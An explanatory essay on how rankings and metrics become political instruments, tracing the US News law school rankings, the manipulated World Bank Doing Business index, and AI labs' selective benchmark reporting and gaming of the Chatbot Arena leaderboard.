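# How the choice of AI metrics becomes a political instrument and changes what AI labs optimize

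## How rankings change the institutions they rank

Companies, governments and journalists compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems mainly by their test scores. When a company releases a new model, it publishes the model's scores beside those of its rivals. Politicians cite similar numbers to argue that their country leads or lags, and lawmakers have begun to write tests into statutes. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 studies that criticize such tests, reports that the European Union's AI Act relies on them in several places, including the rules for deciding which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". Developers also spend money to score well. The review cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on a single reasoning test.

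People have more reason to influence a score when more depends on it. For AI metrics, this raises the questions of who chooses the tests and scoring rules, who gains from the results, and what developers change about their models to score well. Universities and national governments have been subject to powerful rankings for much longer than AI developers have, and researchers have documented in some detail how the rankings affected them.

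### Metrics, benchmarks and capture

A metric is a rule that turns some property of an AI system, a company or a country into a number, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly or the number of days it takes to register a firm. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. A leaderboard is a public list that ranks models by their scores.

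An aggregate index combines several benchmarks or indicators into one number, so someone has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose model A scores 90 in mathematics and 60 in law, while model B scores 70 and 75. With equal weights, A leads by 75 to 72.5. If law counts double, B leads by 73.3 to 70.

Capture occurs when a party with a stake in a test's result gains control over how the test is designed, run or published. The term comes from the study of regulation, where economists applied it to agencies that had come to serve the industries they supervised. A party can capture a test without forging data, by controlling which results are made public. AI testing is open to capture from the start because the companies that build and sell models also design and promote many of the tests. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, point out that the same evaluations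 serve as marketing, as tools of governance and as evidence for or against regulation.

### How developers train and score a language model

Most of the AI systems in these comparisons are language models, and their training begins with pretraining. A training program feeds the model an enormous body of text, cut into short pieces called tokens. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. Developers measure the pretraining loss on text that the model has not seen. Over N tokens the loss is L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token | the tokens before it), so a lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is e^L, the same quantity on another scale. At a perplexity of 8, the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to pick among eight equally likely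 tokens.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces whole answers or carries out whole tasks. Each attempt receives a reward, and the training program makes the kinds of output that earned high rewards more likely. The reward can come from human ratings, a second model that imitates such ratings, or an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. Once the model is finished, an evaluator gives it a benchmark's tasks and applies the scoring rule to its answers. The result also depends on the wording of the instructions and on the number of attempts and the tools the evaluator allows. Benchmarks can also affect training. Their questions may appear in the pretraining text, which researchers call contamination, and the model may then recall answers instead of working them out. Developers may also choose reinforcement-learning tasks that resemble a benchmark. This can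 happen in good faith, because a lab (a company or institute that trains large models) that checks every new version against the same few tests will tend to keep whatever raises those scores.

### Why measures fail when people aim at them

The best-known warning about such targets comes from monetary policy. Around 1970, British officials believed they had found a stable statistical relation between interest rates and the demand for money, and they hoped to use it to control the money supply. The relation broke down when they tried. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, generalized from this in a 1975 paper, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once policymakers try to use it for control. The popular wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes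 a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Strathern's version of Goodhart's law is catchier but somewhat too strong. Goodhart's point was that a metric correlates with what people care about under the conditions in which they first observed the correlation, and that trying to control the metric changes those conditions. How much of the correlation survives varies from case to case and has to be determined empirically.

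The American psychologist Donald Campbell described a second kind of damage. In a 1976 paper on evaluating social programmes, he argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples came from Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, where schools paid private contractors according to their pupils' gains on achievement tests. One contractor turned out to be teaching the answers to questions on the test that determined its pay. The scores no longer measured how much the children knew, which is Goodhart's problem. The damage Campbell had in mind was that the children had also spent lessons memorising test items, and a more secure test would not have restored that time.

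The historian Theodore Porter gave an influential explanation of why institutions keep turning to numbers, even fragile ones. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), he found that quantification usually grows where experts are weak and outsiders distrust them. "Quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide," he wrote. French state engineers in the nineteenth century, an elite corps with secure standing, calculated a great deal but relied on their own judgement for the final decision. The US Army Corps of Engineers, by contrast, had to defend its dams and canals against railways, power companies and rival agencies, and under that pressure it developed cost-benefit analysis into strict, uniform rules.

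AI policy fits this description fairly well. Governments have to judge systems they did not build, on questions where experts disagree, and relying on a test score makes their decisions look impartial. Abdu and Jacobs argue that AI evaluations borrow their authority from technical standards that specialists agree on and a recognised professional body then approves. Many evaluations have not gone through this process. When governments use a score from one of them to settle a policy question, they in effect let the people who wrote the test make the policy.

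### Law schools and *U.S. News*

In *Rankings and Reactivity*, a 2007 study of American law schools, the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder traced how the tendency described by Goodhart and Campbell works inside organisations. They use "reactivity" to mean that people change their behaviour because they are being measured. The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked law schools every year since 1990, and its list dominated the field at the time of the study. Its formula gave 40 percent of the weight to reputation surveys, 25 percent to the selectivity of admissions, 20 percent to graduates' success in finding work and 15 percent to the school's resources. Espeland and Sauder interviewed more than a hundred deans, professors and administrators, visited schools, talked to prospective students and read admissions statistics and internal documents.

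"Rankings and Reactivity", a study of US law schools, identifies two mechanisms. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a ranking creates the differences it is supposed to record. Small differences in score can put two schools of nearly equal quality ten places apart. Applicants with good test results then prefer the higher school, which raises its selectivity figure the following year. The reputation survey also reinforces earlier rankings. It asked deans, professors and practising lawyers to grade well over a hundred schools, most of which they barely knew, and many relied on what they remembered, often last year's ranking. University presidents sometimes used the rank to decide how much money the law school would get.

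The other mechanism is commensuration, which means measuring unlike things on one scale. Law schools that trained working adults for local practice had once been different in kind from those that produced professors and judges, but the rankings placed both on the same scale. Commensuration also directs attention to what is measured. The formula included the median score on the law school admission test (LSAT) but not an applicant's years of work as a nurse, so admissions officers who wanted to admit the nurse had to consider how much she would lower their school's rank. Several administrators said scholarship money had moved from students in need to students with high scores.

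Some schools went further and changed the numbers without changing much else. *U.S. News* at first counted only full-time entering students, so a school could raise its median test score by admitting applicants with weaker scores to its part-time programme. Other schools hired their own unemployed graduates for short jobs around the date of the employment count. GSRA's *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), an article about Espeland and Sauder's later book, reports that *U.S. News* and the American Bar Association later tightened the rules so that a job in a beauty salon no longer counted the same as one in a law firm. Sauder called this "a continual game" in which schools find a way around each improvement.

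Many deans told the researchers that they thought the ranking was misleading, but a school that refused to compete would have fallen as others climbed. *Rating the Rankings*, Espeland and Sauder's summary for general readers, stresses that because rank is relative, one school's rise necessarily means another's fall, which pushes schools to spend on improving their numbers whatever the educational merit.

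Interviews of this kind are good evidence of how people reasoned and what they did, but weaker evidence of how much the rankings changed law schools. Nearly every accredited law school was ranked, so there were no comparable unranked schools, and tuition and the market for lawyers were changing over the same years. Espeland and Sauder made one useful comparison, with American business schools, which several publications rank by different formulas. A business school that does badly on one list can usually cite a better result on another, so its dean has less to fear from any single ranking.

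### The World Bank counts procedures

The Doing Business index ranked countries, and its sponsor, the World Bank, is an international lender with a political relationship to every country on the list. The index grew out of a 2002 academic paper, *The Regulation of Entry*, in which Simeon Djankov and co-authors counted the steps needed to start a firm in 85 countries. The Bank's annual report began with 5 indicators and 133 countries in its 2004 edition and later covered 190 countries, according to the World Bank's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*. By the end, the index used about 490,000 data points a year to calculate 41 indicators on 10 topics, such as starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes.

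Most of the data described a hypothetical standard firm in a country's largest business city. In eleven countries with more than 100 million people, including China, the Bank added the second-largest, according to the data catalogue of QoG, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg. A country's score measured its distance from the best practice the Bank had observed anywhere. For starting a business, the Bank measured the number of procedures, the days they took, their cost and the legally required minimum capital, and lower values nearly always meant a better score.

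This system counted a safety inspection as a delay and did not measure its benefits. Trade unions and the International Labour Organization objected to how the index treated workers' protections, and the Bank eventually removed the labour indicators. Critics also said that the numbers mostly described the law on paper. Two researchers compared the numbers with surveys of firms and found that companies in some low-ranked countries got construction permits faster than companies in better-ranked countries.

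*The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) gives the fullest account of how the World Bank's Doing Business index affected governments. The Bank published its data for several years without a full ranking, then deliberately introduced one in 2006. A 2005 staff paper explained the appeal: "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win." Governments soon began asking the Bank how to raise their rank, which is not the same as asking how to regulate well. Doshi and colleagues collected 51 news stories from 2016 in which senior officials of 26 countries spoke about the index. Half of those countries' governments had publicly promised to reach a particular rank. Russia's president had decreed a climb from 120th place in 2011 to 20th in 2018. Georgia had earlier announced that it would go from 100th into the top 20 within two years, and it stood 7th in the *Doing Business 2020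 rankings*.

Countries might have changed their laws even without the ranking, since deregulation was already in fashion. Doshi and colleagues tested whether the rules for starting a business eased faster after the full ranking came out in 2006, using data on 134 countries and controlling for income, growth, type of government and World Bank loans. All four measures fell faster. When the model also allowed for a steady downward trend, a break in 2006 remained for only two of them, the cost of starting a firm (about 5 percent) and the number of procedures (about 2 percent). Both results are significant only at the 10 percent level. Because the full ranking came out for all countries at once, the method cannot separate its effect from other worldwide changes that year.

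The evidence on how governments organised themselves is more telling. More than 50 states had committees that used the Bank's indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, these states made 2.7 reforms a year and rose 11 places on average, while the others made 1.2 and dropped 13. Eager reformers are more likely to set up a committee, and nobody recorded when the committees began. But the states with committees also gained more from each reform, about 1.03 places against 0.55, as one would expect if officials were picking the reforms that improved their rank.

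The researchers also ran an experiment to test whether governments were right to worry about investors. They asked 150 American investment professionals how likely they would be to recommend investing in an unnamed emerging economy. Everyone saw the same figures for growth, inflation, unemployment and income. One group also read that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, another read that it ranked 130th, and a third saw no rank. On a seven-point scale, the group that saw 30th place scored 1.1 points higher than the group that saw 130th. The group with no rank answered nearly the same as the group that saw 30th, so most of the difference came from the bad rank. Controlling for the investors' backgrounds shrinks the gap between the bad rank and no rank from about 1 point to 0.6, which is only marginally significant. The experiment suggests that governments had reason to fear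 a low rank, but it measured only what people said about a hypothetical country, and the researchers do not claim that a better rank brings in investment.

India's government shaped reforms around the World Bank's Doing Business ranking and used rankings in domestic politics. Narendra Modi campaigned on the country's poor position and, as prime minister, promised to raise it from 130th to 50th and later to 30th. About a month after he announced the effort, a government department published 46 proposals that followed the Bank's sub-indicators almost item by item. The time to register a business fell from 27 days to one. The central government and the Bank also set up a ranking of India's states, and in one edition Modi's party led the governments of seven of the top ten. When the chief minister of Bihar, an opponent of Modi, asked for a debate on development before a state election, Modi's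 finance minister replied that Bihar ranked 21st and that the debate was over, saying, "The economy speaks through statistics and not through debate." India rose 30 places to 100th in the 2018 edition of Doing Business, and Modi gave a major speech about it.

Some of these reforms, such as one-day registration, may well have been good for Indian firms. Doshi and colleagues take no position on the reforms' quality, but they show that the index influenced which ones India chose and gave its leaders a number to use against their domestic opponents.

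### How China kept its rank

In the same edition, China kept its previous year's rank of 78th when it should have dropped to 85th. The Bank commissioned an investigation from the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers collected about five million documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. According to their report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), this happened while the Bank was campaigning to raise more capital from its member states, including China. Chinese officials had complained for months that the ranking ignored their reforms.

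On 16 October 2017 the Doing Business team approved the final report, with China in 85th place, and sent it to the printer. The next day aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, met the team's leaders and asked for a calculation that added Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have lifted China to 70th. On 18 October Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled the idea out for political reasons. The team next considered using only the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of the usual weighted average of the two, but the same rule would have helped other large countries. Finally a small group, working with Djankov, by then an adviser to Georgieva, looked for individual data points that somebody could reasonably question and found three.

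One of the three changes concerned a Chinese law on secured loans, to which the team had at first given only partial credit. A leader of the team told the investigators that the law suited the purpose because experts disagreed about its effect and, since it was unique to China, a change would not affect any other country's data. Together, the three changes raised China's score by less than one point out of 100, but this moved it up seven places because nearby countries had similar scores. According to the senior director who oversaw the work, Georgieva thanked him for doing his "bit for multilateralism".

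The people at the centre dispute much of this. Georgieva said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role, in a statement reproduced in niepelt.ch's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*. Djankov denied any part in revising the report, but Machen and colleagues did not find his denial credible, given emails and building-access records. They found no proof that Kim ordered improper changes, and they did not accuse Chinese officials of anything improper. There is much less doubt that data were altered. The Bank's internal auditors interviewed 15 members of the team for the World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020). Nine said they had been pressured, directly or indirectly, to manipulate data, and eight of the nine said they had done it.

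The 2020 edition had problems of its own. Jordan was about to head the list of countries that had improved most. Djankov, who now directed the unit, told the team to find a way to move it down, and when Jordan's data proved correct, the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice on matters that the index measured, and Djankov had publicly predicted that it would make large gains. Azerbaijan lost ground because Djankov did not believe in its reforms and told the team to leave three of them out, although the team had checked and confirmed most of its data. The Bank later published corrections, which Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* and Scroll.in's *Ease of doing business* report:

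| Country | Edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 62 | 63 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 16 | 16 |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 34 | 28 |

The largest error in the table is seven places, and one country's overall rank was unaffected. But countries were also recognized for how much they improved. With the correct data, Saudi Arabia would have lost its title as the most improved economy, and Azerbaijan would have been among the ten best improvers.

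Staff reported the irregularities in June 2020, after Djankov had left. The Bank paused the report in August, stating that its methods had been designed "with no single country in mind" (World Bank, *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement*, 2020). In December, when the World Bank (2020) released its reviews of the data, it still planned to publish the next edition within months, but that edition never appeared. On 16 September 2021, the day it released the WilmerHale findings, the World Bank (2021) discontinued Doing Business and promised a new approach to assessing the business climate.

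### Three stages, and what counts as evidence

The law schools and the Doing Business index went through similar stages, and AI metrics can be examined in the same way. First, an institution adopts a metric, usually because people want a comparison and have none. This involves value judgments, often made without much discussion, as when the World Bank decided to count what rules cost a firm but not what they do for its workers. Then others write the metric into decisions. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, used Doing Business sub-indicators in awarding money, and at least three other international indexes used the Bank's data as components, so an error in that data could spread to them. Finally, people game the metric and fight over it. These stages can overlap, as when unions were attacking the labour indicators while presidents were still announcing target ranks.

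When a metric favours the party that publishes it, that is only weak evidence that the metric is a political instrument, because every metric has errors and any error helps somebody. A bad method can produce a pattern that looks like malice, which may have happened with Chile. In January 2018 the World Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the Bank had manipulated its Doing Business rankings to the disadvantage of Chile's socialist government, and then withdrew the claim. Sandefur and Wadhwa, in *Chart of the Week #3*, concluded that the conspiracy theory was probably not credible, and that the Doing Business numbers were not credible either.

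The order of events is much better evidence. An honest reviser chooses a method before seeing whom it will help. In China's case, officials knew which result they wanted and tried one method after another until they got it. Timing can reveal a political choice even when the method is sound. In 2019 a member of the team proposed a new way to score the protection of minority shareholders, for use in later editions after consultation. Djankov brought it forward by a year after hearing that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. The Bank's managers later called the change technically sound and said the team had applied it to all countries alike. Both statements can be true even though Djankov chose the date for its effect on Azerbaijan.

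It also matters whether people treat a metric the same way when the result goes against them. A government that cites an index when its rank rises but attacks the method when its rank falls is using the index as an argument. Sometimes the sponsor openly states a political purpose, as the Bank's staff did in 2005. Having such an open purpose isn't corrupt, and a number designed to push governments can still be accurate. Rules set in advance, errors in all directions and corrections that embarrass the publisher all suggest that a measure is merely imperfect.

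The Doing Business affair is unusually well documented because the Bank opened its email to outside lawyers. Before that, a reader of the 2018 edition could have seen only that China had stayed at 78th, which looked unremarkable. People who study AI metrics seldom see internal emails and mostly have to rely on public scores, announcement dates and rule changes, so their findings of political intent will usually have to be more tentative than the one against the Bank.

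## How AI companies choose which scores to show

From the founding of the field in 1956 until about 1987, AI researchers worked on competing theories of intelligence and had no agreed way to tell which was ahead (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, *Position*, 2026). In the United States, much of their money came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Veteran language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) called it "patient money" because DARPA did not demand specific results. They judged each other's work by watching demonstrations, and one remembered the performance metric as "Oh my God it does that?"

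### Shared tests win over funders and sceptics

In the 1980s DARPA began to ask for numerical results. It funded a well-defined evaluation of speech-to-text programs, and IBM helped develop a format that researchers call the Common Task Framework, according to *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024). The organisers give all competitors the same task and data, withhold some test questions, and use a program to calculate the scores. A funder could then see whether a project was improving without deciding whose theory of intelligence was right. AI had disappointed its backers more than once by then, so DARPA's request fits the pattern Porter found among American army engineers.

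Researchers also gained from the arrangement. They could make a small change, run the test again and keep the change if the score rose, which they call hill climbing. Newcomers could compete without knowing anyone in the field. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how David Aha, then a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download, and how ranking programs by their results on such data became the core of applied machine learning for decades.

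The best argument for benchmarks comes from ImageNet, an image-recognition contest that ran from 2010 to 2017. In 2012 a neural network trained on graphics chips won it, although many researchers had regarded such networks (the method now called deep learning) as a dead end. The sceptics changed their minds because the method had done well on a test they already understood. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson thinks that without ImageNet and similar tests, the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning.

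Bernard Koch and David Peterson argued in 2024 that the same system later narrowed the field, a case that Eriksson and colleagues summarise. Several alternatives to deep learning, such as Bayesian networks and support vector machines, faded rapidly after about 2014. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to benchmarks that reward accuracy above all, since deep learning reliably becomes more accurate with more data and computing power. If only a record score earns a good publication, they write, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods".

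It is hard to say how much of this narrowing the benchmarks caused, since the other methods may have faded because they worked less well. But benchmarks have misled researchers before. Lotfi and colleagues note that support vector machines did better than neural networks on the benchmarks of the late 1990s, and most researchers switched to them. Neural networks overtook support vector machines once researchers had bigger datasets and faster chips, but by then only a minority were still working on neural networks.

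### From papers to launch announcements

An academic researcher who claimed a record score usually had to get the claim past reviewers, who could ask why an obvious comparison was missing. Most of the scores the public now sees come from company blog posts and press releases, where the company chooses the comparisons.

For *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark mentioned in the main announcements of 139 model releases in 2025. The releases came from 11 labs: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI, and the Chinese labs Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The researchers left out technical papers and model cards (the documents in which labs describe a model's limits and risks) because they wanted to know what labs tell the general public. The announcements for 27 releases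 mentioned no benchmarks, while those for the other 112 mentioned 231 different ones in total.

Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2 percent) appeared in only one lab's announcements, and 89 (38.5 percent) appeared in a single release. The most popular, AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition for school pupils, appeared in 46.8 percent of the announcements. The tenth most popular appeared in about a quarter. Someone comparing two new models from different labs will therefore often find few tests that both labs reported.

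These percentages count every benchmark once, however often labs cite it, so they give a lot of weight to obscure tests. The sample also includes models that produce images, sound or video, which need their own tests. Labs also have a good reason to drop a test once every model scores near the top. More importantly, nobody outside the labs knows which tests the labs ran but didn't report. The data show that labs have a lot of freedom to pick flattering results, but not how often they do.

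Labs also differ in what they say a test measures. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of programming, but only 53.7 percent of the announcements presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under reasoning. xAI first listed it under coding and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence", while Alibaba has used labels as vague as "text". The reasoning label is defensible because programming requires reasoning, but a reader who sees a high score for "reasoning" will probably assume that the model also reasons well about subjects LiveCodeBench does not test, such as contracts or medical symptoms.

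Labs also cite GPQA Diamond, the second most popular test in the sample, as evidence of general knowledge and reasoning, although 90 percent of its questions are about chemistry and physics. This set of very hard science questions was designed to help researchers study how people can supervise an AI system whose answers even experts struggle to check.

Companies increasingly write the tests too. Across all the benchmarks in the sample, 43.9 percent of authors worked in industry and 39 percent at universities. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3 and 33 percent. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a lab had wholly or partly created and then used to advertise its own model, ten of them from OpenAI. A lab may have a good reason to do this, since no suitable test may exist for a new kind of product, but it then chooses both the questions and which results to publish.

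Criticism of a test seems to have little effect on whether companies show its scores. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29 percent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, had official answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60 percent of that year's mentions of the test came after this report. None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with bias, safety or potential harm. Labs usually put such results in model cards, which fewer people read.

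AI labs have many tests to choose from, so no single ranking dominates them. In this they are more like American business schools than law schools. This probably protects them from the worst distortions, but it also lets almost every lab announce a lead in something. That freedom matters again when DeepSeek compares itself with American rivals.

People who choose models professionally appear to discount these claims. Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 Americans who used benchmarks in research, product development or policy. Those in product development and policy said that a low score could rule a model out, but that they would not adopt a model just because it scored high. Academic researchers trusted the scores more. The sample is small, and Hardy and colleagues recruited it partly through their own contacts, but the interviews suggest that selective scores mislead the general public more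 than they mislead professional buyers.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a rating

A public leaderboard should solve much of this problem, because someone other than the lab runs the test and publishes the result. The best known is Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Arena calls each comparison a battle.

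Counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also serves to rank chess and video-game players. It gives every model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

A program then finds the model strengths that make the recorded votes most probable and converts them to a points scale. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64 percent of the votes between them. The program can compare two models that were never matched directly, as long as a chain of common opponents connects them. But the method assumes that the votes behind each rating are a fair sample of how that model performs.

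Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that Arena's practices violated this assumption and favoured a few large companies. They combined records of about two million battles, covering 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025. Eight of the thirteen authors worked for Cohere, an AI company with models on Arena. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in unusually few battles.

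### Private tests and Llama 4

Arena lets a lab test an unreleased model under a code name. Users vote on it as usual, and the lab receives the results privately. In early 2025 a lab could enter many versions of a model at once, release the one that did best and leave the other scores unpublished. To find out which labs were doing this, Singh and colleagues collected battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models which company had made them. Models sometimes answer such questions wrongly, so this method can misidentify them. The researchers attributed 27 private versions to Meta and 10 to Google, and found none from a university. They attributed another 16 to Meta on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

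Meta ran its tests just before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025. One of the models, Maverick, entered Arena's public leaderboard in second place. Users then noticed that this version differed from the one Meta offered for download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and promised to change its rules.

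Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (quoted in Branford and Kraft, 2026, *The Benchmark Trap*). Arena's statement and LeCun's remark are good evidence that Meta advertised Llama 4 with scores from a version that people could not download, but neither shows what the 27 private tests were for. Meta may have used them to choose among candidate models, since developers normally end up with several.

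### The best of N

Even a lab with no better model to offer can gain from repeated tests. Suppose it enters N identical copies of a model whose true rating is R. Each measured rating equals R plus a random error, because each copy faces different users and questions. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected value of the highest rating is R + c(N)σ, where

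c(N) = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx.

φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, Φ(x) is the probability that a single error is below x, and the integral runs over all values of x. For ten copies, c is about 1.54, so the lab can expect its best result to be about 1.54 standard deviations above the true value.

Cohere's own trial gives a rough estimate of σ. In March 2025 the company entered two copies of a small model without telling Arena that they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. If these are the usual 95 percent margins, σ is roughly 10.

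| Identical copies tested | Expected best, in standard deviations above the truth | Expected gain in points if σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

Cohere's two copies of the same model scored 17 points apart on the leaderboard. With a gap that small, the higher-scoring copy would win about 52 percent of the votes against the other, a difference hardly any user would notice, yet four other models ranked between them. Ranks in the Doing Business index were just as sensitive to small changes in score.

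Arena replied that the two ratings did not really differ because their margins of error overlapped. This is correct, and chance would produce a gap of about that size between identical copies. But most people who look at a leaderboard read only the rank.

Arena's better argument is that such luck does not last. The error halves when the number of votes quadruples. After the release, new users vote on the winning copy, and its rating drifts back towards R. In Arena's own simulation, the best of 50 identical models with 3,000 votes each gained only about 11 points. Singh and colleagues had reported much larger effects from their own simulation, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, with about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. By the formula above, these figures would require a σ of about 65 and 27 respectively. Random error on Arena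 is much smaller than that, so the figures can only be right if the versions differ in strength.

Versions of a model often score differently. Cohere also entered two variants of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, and they scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models in between. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out Arena's objections, argues that this is not a problem because helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job.

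Simple arithmetic can separate the two effects, real advantage and luck. If ten versions have true ratings with a standard deviation of 20 points, and measurement adds an error with a standard deviation of 10, the measured ratings have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22.4. The best measured rating should then be about 34 points above the average. About four fifths of that lead, or 28 points, reflects a real advantage with Arena's voters and will remain however many new votes are collected, while the other 7 points are luck and will disappear.

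Arena is right that the effect of luck is small and temporary, but the lasting part of the gain is also open to objection. It reflects what Arena's voters like, which may not be what other users need. A company that enters ten versions also has its best one compared with the single, typical version of a company that enters one. Willison thought Arena avoided this issue in its first reply to the paper. He added that the public could have learned something useful from the hidden scores about how well each company builds models.

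### Who gets the votes and the questions

Labs also learn from Arena what its users ask. A company that hosts its own model sees every question Arena users ask it. A developer whose model was hosted by another firm could request only 20 percent of the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2 percent of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4 percent. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34 percent of all battles, while no model from the small company Reka exceeded 3.3 percent.

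Arena objected that the paper undercounted open models, which took part in 40.9 percent of battles by Arena's statistics. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. The paper, by Singh and colleagues, gives 8.9 percent for fully open-source models and 29.7 percent for open-weight ones, whose internal numbers anyone can download but whose developers keep other parts private. These add up to 38.6 percent, close to Arena's figure. Arena said it did show some models more often than others, favouring the best ones, whoever made them, to give users a better experience.

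Old questions are useful to developers because users repeat some of them. Of the questions that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3 percent came up again word for word in January. To see how much a developer could gain from such data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of one language model. The first copy's training examples included none from Arena battles, the second's included 30 percent and the third's 70 percent, with the rest coming from Cohere's ordinary material. Each copy then answered 500 difficult questions from the ArenaHard test, and another AI model, GPT-4o, compared the answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

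The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5 percent of the comparisons, the second copy won 42.7 percent and the third won 49.9 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the three scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent, so training on Arena data had not made the model more knowledgeable. These results don't show whether it made the answers more useful or only better suited to the judge.

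Arena pointed out that no human had voted in this experiment. The researchers had relied on the 98.6 percent correlation between ArenaHard results and Arena's rankings. But that correlation comes from models developed in the ordinary way, and by Goodhart's argument it may weaken for a model trained specifically on Arena data. The experiment shows that such data can greatly improve results on a closely related test, but not that a lab could double its win rate with Arena's users or that any lab trained its models this way.

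Singh and colleagues also criticised how Arena retires models. Arena had officially listed 47 as retired, but they counted 205 that it had almost stopped showing to users. A retired model keeps a rating based on the questions people asked while it was active, but the mix of questions changes over time. Questions in Russian, for instance, rose from 1 percent of the total in April 2023 to 15.7 percent in December 2024. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through also changed the final order of the other three.

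### What Arena has changed

Arena denied having a secret policy and referred to its rules from March 2024. In those rules, LMSYS (2024), which then ran the leaderboard, said it would list only models that the public could use. But in its reply to the paper, Arena promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that every company may test several variants. The earlier rules had evidently not made this clear, which may be why universities did not take part.

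LMArena's revised *Chatbot Arena Policy* contains that sentence, and Arena has kept a public list of retired models since June 2025. By April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a company that wanted a score on the leaderboard before its model's release had to confirm in writing that it would release the identical model. This closes the loophole that Meta had used. If a score rests on votes from before the release, Arena marks it as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Each rank now appears with the best and worst positions that the margins of error allow.

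The operators of the Arena leaderboard have also become more open about their choices. When Arena first corrected its ratings for the length and formatting of answers, some small models dropped below most of the leading ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Since July 2025 it has recorded such changes in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In May 2026 it reported there that users in one new type of battle favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been talking to. Arena now adjusts for both biases.

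Arena has not adopted the main recommendation of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al.), which was to publish every score and let nobody withdraw one. As of October 2026, the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still let companies test several anonymous versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before the test is complete. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also suggested a fixed limit, such as three versions at a time, but the only limit is Arena's capacity. Fresh votes on the chosen version remove most of the luck involved in picking the highest of several scores, but a company that tested more versions keeps the advantage of having had more to choose from.

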